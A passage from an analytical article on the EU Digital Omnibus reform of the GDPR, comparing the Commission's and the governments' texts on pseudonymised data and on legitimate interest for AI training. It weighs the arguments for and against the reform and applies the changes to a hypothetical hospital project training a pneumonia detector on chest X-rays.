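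The definition of personal data does not change. A new article (25a in Cornelißen's account) deals with pseudonymised data instead, and Cornelißen sees it as a way to bring back part of what the Commission wanted. Under the article, pseudonymised data are not personal for a third party that cannot identify the people behind them, which largely follows the SRB judgment. A processor acting on someone else's instructions always remains subject to the GDPR. The EDPB would explain how pseudonymisation and anonymisation should work in practice.

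The governments' text differs from the Commission's mainly in how it treats data that is passed on. The Commission wanted data to stay outside the GDPR for a company that cannot identify anybody, even if a later recipient could. In the governments' text, giving coded data to a recipient who can identify the people counts as processing personal data again. The presidency worked on this point in particular, and a June note from the Council of the EU (2026) records a new paragraph on it.

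| | Law today | Commission, November 2025 | Governments, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interest for AI | possible, case by case | confirmed in Article 88c | confirmed in Article 88bis |
| Balancing test | required | required | required |
| Objecting | reasons needed, controller can refuse | unconditional | reasons needed, controller can refuse |
| Incidental sensitive data | no specific exception | exception with safeguards | exception with safeguards |
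| Definition of personal data | – | narrower | unchanged, with a new article on coded data |

### Would AI training become automatically lawful?

noyb's *AI* (2026) describes the same text very differently. It says that processing "in the context of AI" would automatically be lawful, because the law would assume that a company's interest overrides everybody else's. Cornelißen says that the balancing test remains, because it is part of Article 6(1)(f).

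Cornelißen's reading fits the provision better. A company that relies on Article 6(1)(f) has to meet all of its conditions, and a reference to it in Article 88bis does not remove the third, the balancing test. Similarly, Recital 47 of the GDPR says that direct marketing may count as a legitimate interest, but the EDPB still expects marketers to carry out the full assessment. A company that read Article 88bis as permission to skip that assessment would be taking a considerable risk.

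The critics also have a more cautious argument that is harder to dismiss. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement from the European teachers' unions, warns that recognising AI in the law could create a presumption that AI processing has great value to society, and so tilt the balance against students and staff. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* makes a similar point about large-scale reuse. The GDPR describes direct marketing as a possible legitimate interest only in a recital, whereas the same statement about AI would be in a binding article, and a judge could reasonably infer that the article was meant to change something. Most likely, nobody would dispute the first condition any more, and companies would cite the article when arguing about the third.

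noyb is right that the safeguards in the text add little. They refer to Article 21 and to Article 24, which already obliges controllers to take suitable measures to comply with the GDPR. The leaked September draft had been weaker still, according to ETUCE, without the Commission's protections on children, minimisation, transparency and the right to object. The reference to Article 21 restores part of the last of these.

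Accounts of Germany's vote also conflict. noyb says the text passed with German support, but Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, a report for the German news site netzpolitik.org, says Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. Rudl's account is more specific and gives the German government's reasons, including the lack of an impact assessment and details of the cookie rules. None of those reasons concerns Article 88bis, so Germany may have backed the AI rule but rejected the package. The three countries together have about 21 per cent of the EU's population. Blocking a text takes at least four countries with more than 35 per cent, so the position could pass without them.

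### The case for the reform and the case against it

Supporters of the changes mainly cite compliance costs and legal uncertainty. Thomas Byrne, an Irish minister, said the changes would reduce those costs and help European firms compete, according to White. DIGITALEUROPE, which represents technology companies, says in *Digital omnibus* (2026) that industry has complained for years about uncertainty over pseudonymisation. A company that wants to train one model for 27 countries must now guess how each authority will weigh the same facts. The Meta dispute supports this complaint, since the Irish authority let the training start while the Hamburg authority was preparing to stop it.

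Many supporters found the governments' version too timid. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise (Svenskt Näringsliv) called an earlier retreat a step in entirely the wrong direction. DIGITALEUROPE had described even the Commission's proposal as largely an administrative clean-up. Truth on the Market was concerned that new wording would achieve little unless enforcement also changed, and noted that the compromise gave the EDPB a larger role. That criticism has some force, because a company would still depend on how regulators apply the balancing test. Lokke Moerel, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, argued in an IAPP article that the Commission's AI provisions would create more problems than they solved.

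Opponents reply that the savings would go to the wrong companies. Schrems calls the reform a "digital expropriation" and says it would let Google, Meta and Microsoft reuse data they have collected over decades, including data about people who were never their customers. noyb adds that most European firms would gain less because they have less data and capital, and that data they store on foreign platforms could end up with American or Chinese developers. The cloud-computing study by Demirer and colleagues suggested that compliance costs small firms more per record, so a clearer rule could help them too, though it would not give them the data that large platforms hold. Nobody has measured whether the help to small firms would outweigh the large platforms' advantage. noyb also objects that the Commission used a fast-track procedure without assessing the effect on fundamental rights.

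Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026) summarises the broader objections that Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law at London Metropolitan University, made in a paper in October. He thinks the GDPR, as the Court of Justice interprets it, already strictly limits automated decisions by AI. He welcomes the withdrawal of the new definition of personal data but sees continuing attempts to revive it, which he thinks would breach the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. He also criticises the AI Act for allowing the use of sensitive data to look for bias, because he thinks this weakens the rules where people need them most.

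Korff's warning about the definition applies less to the governments' text than to the Commission's. The rule on onward transmission closes the most obvious loophole, and much of the rest restates what the court decided in 2025. Still, a company will usually be the first to judge whether it can identify anybody, and IQVIA's mistake about its million Italian patients shows that this judgment can be badly wrong.

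The negotiations have not moved since October. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, according to Rudl, and only then can it start talks with the governments and the Commission. Opposition has continued. In November, netzpolitik.org's topic page *Digitaler Omnibus* described a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data-protection rights.

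### What it would change for the three hospitals

Article 88bis would confirm that building a pneumonia detector is a legitimate interest, which the American developer could already argue. Public hospitals would gain nothing, because public authorities cannot use Article 6(1)(f) for their official tasks, and an article that merely refers to that basis would presumably leave that restriction unchanged.

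The Article 9 ban, the harder obstacle, would remain. The new exception covers sensitive data that enter a training set by accident, but all 10,000 X-rays are health data that the developer collects on purpose. If the developer relied on the exception, the duty to delete sensitive data would apply to the entire training set. The hospitals would still need explicit consent or a national research law, with different conditions in Germany, France and Spain.

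The same picture could therefore have a different status in two training sets. If a patient posts his chest X-ray on Facebook, the image is incidental when a chatbot developer scrapes it among billions of others, but not when the pneumonia developer finds it by searching for X-rays. This distinction is defensible, because people who collect health data deliberately can plan for consent or research approval, while a scraper cannot know in advance whose illness it will find. But the law would then be less strict for developers of a general chatbot than for developers of a tool whose only purpose is to detect a disease.

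The exception could help the hospitals slightly. Radiologists' reports sometimes mention a patient's religion, for example because he refuses blood transfusions. The developer has no use for this information, and the new rule would set out what it should do when its filters miss such a sentence.

The article on pseudonymised data is more useful because the developer could cite the GDPR itself, instead of a judgment about bank creditors, to argue that coded images are not personal data in its hands. The same reasoning would apply to model updates in federated learning. The limits described for coded X-rays would remain. If the developer sent the coded German images to a French clinic that had treated some of the same patients, it would be processing personal data again.

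The hospitals would keep all their own duties. Part of the Commission's proposal would have let researchers skip informing people individually when that takes disproportionate effort, even if they had collected the data directly from those people. That could have spared the hospitals from writing to 10,000 patients. Whether any of this relief survives depends on the negotiations, and EDRi wants the changes to transparency duties deleted.

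The governments' text would also require an organisation to report a data breach to the regulator only if it is likely to pose a high risk to people, and would allow 96 hours instead of 72. A leak of thousands of chest X-rays from a central server would very probably still have to be reported, so the hospitals would gain an extra day to do so.

The European Health Data Space is more promising than the Omnibus for a project like this one, because it supplies the missing Article 9 exception for X-rays from March 2029. Hospitals that want to train models before then should plan on current law, since the Parliament has not yet taken a position and either institution could still change Article 88bis or drop it again.
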